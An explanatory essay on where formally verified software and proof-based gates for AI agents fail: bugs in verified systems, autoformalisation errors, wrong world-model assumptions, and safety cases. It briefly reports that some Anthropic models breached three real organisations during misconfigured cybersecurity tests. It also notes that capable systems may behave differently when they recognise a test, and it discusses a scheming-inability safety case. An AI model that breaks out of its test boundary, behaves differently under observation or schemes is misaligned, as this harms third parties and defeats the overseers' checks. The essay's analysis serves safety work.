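Verified programs have been in use long enough to show where their guarantees fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or produced wrong results.

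| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The proofs worked as intended, since Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols themselves. The verified part of Chapar relied on each message arriving only once, but the connecting code did not ensure this, so a duplicated message could leave the servers with inconsistent data. A gate for AI agents would need similar connecting code to turn an approved request into a real deletion or payment. Fonseca and colleagues also built a toolkit to test the assumptions behind the proofs, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

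The operating-system kernel seL4 is a more encouraging example. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that about 8,700 lines of C code meet the kernel's specification. People had found 16 defects by using the kernel before the proof began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144. The whole project took about 20 person-years. In HACMS, a later American military programme, attackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's onboard computer could not break out of that part to interfere with the flight. ARIA cites HACMS as evidence that verified software can be meaningfully secure.

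The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors, but not the one about the hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, an attack that uses timing to read protected memory on many processors. The kernel's proofs did not cover timing, so its developers had to add defences on the affected machines. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention verified systems that attackers have compromised through physical properties of the hardware.

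Amazon used both proof and testing to develop Cedar, its language for writing access rules. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the developers proved properties of a simple model of the language and wrote a separate, faster program for everyday use. They then ran both on many random inputs and compared the answers. The proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more in various parts of the system.

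The Cedar program used in production has no complete proof of its own, and Cedar relies on tests to check that it matches the proved model. A customer can also write the wrong rule. If a company means to give managers access to salary records but writes "employees" instead, Cedar will follow the rule as written and let every employee read them.

### Errors in translating intentions

Many people who need a specification cannot write formal logic, so some designs have an AI system translate their instructions into it, which is called autoformalisation. The gate can check that the translation follows the grammar of the formal language, but not whether it matches what the person meant.

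Most measurements of translation into formal statements come from mathematics. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) reports that a model trained for this task translated 40.5% of problems correctly on its first attempt in one collection and 26.7% in another. These figures somewhat understate the model's accuracy, because a translation counted as correct only if a computer could prove it equivalent to a reference version. The references can also be wrong. *ReForm* (2025) reports that experts found errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of formal statements that people had written for existing benchmarks.

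*Verina* (2025) tested whether language models could write specifications for small programming tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the original tests, wrote a sound and complete specification 51.0% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but even a low error rate matters when a policy has many rules. If an AI system had a 90% chance of translating each rule correctly, independently of the others, it would have only an 8% chance of correctly translating a whole policy with 24 rules, the number in Tether's.

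People can review a permanent policy before anyone relies on it, but a new specification that the system writes for each request gets no such review unless the user can read formal logic. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people find mistakes in them.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI look for cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "files older than thirty days". One specification measures age from when a file was created, and another from when it was last changed. Only the first would have the agent delete a file created forty days ago and edited yesterday. The user can say whether that file should be deleted without reading either specification. This method cannot find a mistake that all the candidates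 share.

### When the assumed boundary is not the real one

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Such evaluations are supposed to confine attacks to a test environment.

Nothing suggests that these evaluations used formal proofs, but a token could have failed in the same way. Suppose the rule allows an agent to attack only machines that belong to the exercise, and the world model lists their addresses. If the model includes a real company's server by mistake, the agent can prove that attacking the server obeys the rule. A proof that no attack can leave the test network would be equally worthless if somebody had connected the network to the internet. Errors like these would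 violate the assumptions that *Proof-Carrying Contracts* makes about the world model and isolation.

Checks during operation can catch some of these errors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors for self-driving cars that test whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup mode if they don't. Before an evaluation starts, a similar monitor could try to reach a public website from inside the test network and cancel the exercise if it succeeded. It would need to keep repeating this test, since somebody could change the configuration later, and it would still miss any route to the internet that its tests don't use.

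### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long required safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews work on safety cases for AI and counts both formal proofs and the results of attempts to make a system misbehave as evidence.

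A safety case for the agent that deletes files might include these claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Every deletion that the gate permits obeys the rules | Formal proof | A fault in the proof checker |
| The world model describes the disk correctly | Tests on real disks, including folder links | A kind of file that nobody tested |
| The agent cannot delete files without the gate | Attempts by security testers to get round it | A command line that the testers missed |
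| The rules protect the files that matter | Interviews with users and a review of past losses | An old log that is the only record of a mistake |

A proof supports only the first claim. If people estimate the chance of error at zero for that claim and at 2%, 1% and 5% for the others, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 8%. More work on the proof would not lower that figure, but another review of the rules might.

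Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to make a positive case for safety, and accept that it may combine theory with experiments. But they doubt that tests alone can provide high confidence that a very capable system is safe, because it might behave differently when it recognises a test.

A safety case's flexibility is also a weakness, because no proof checker can reject a bad argument. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe. Independent reviewers can reduce this risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one such review, of a safety case published by Google DeepMind. Before the review began,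 a DeepMind researcher had to clarify what the main claim was supposed to be.

DeepMind argued that its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against their developers. Such an argument has to be made again for each more capable model, and eventually it will fail. A proof about the gate would still hold for a new model, but the tests of whether an agent can get around the gate would have to be repeated.
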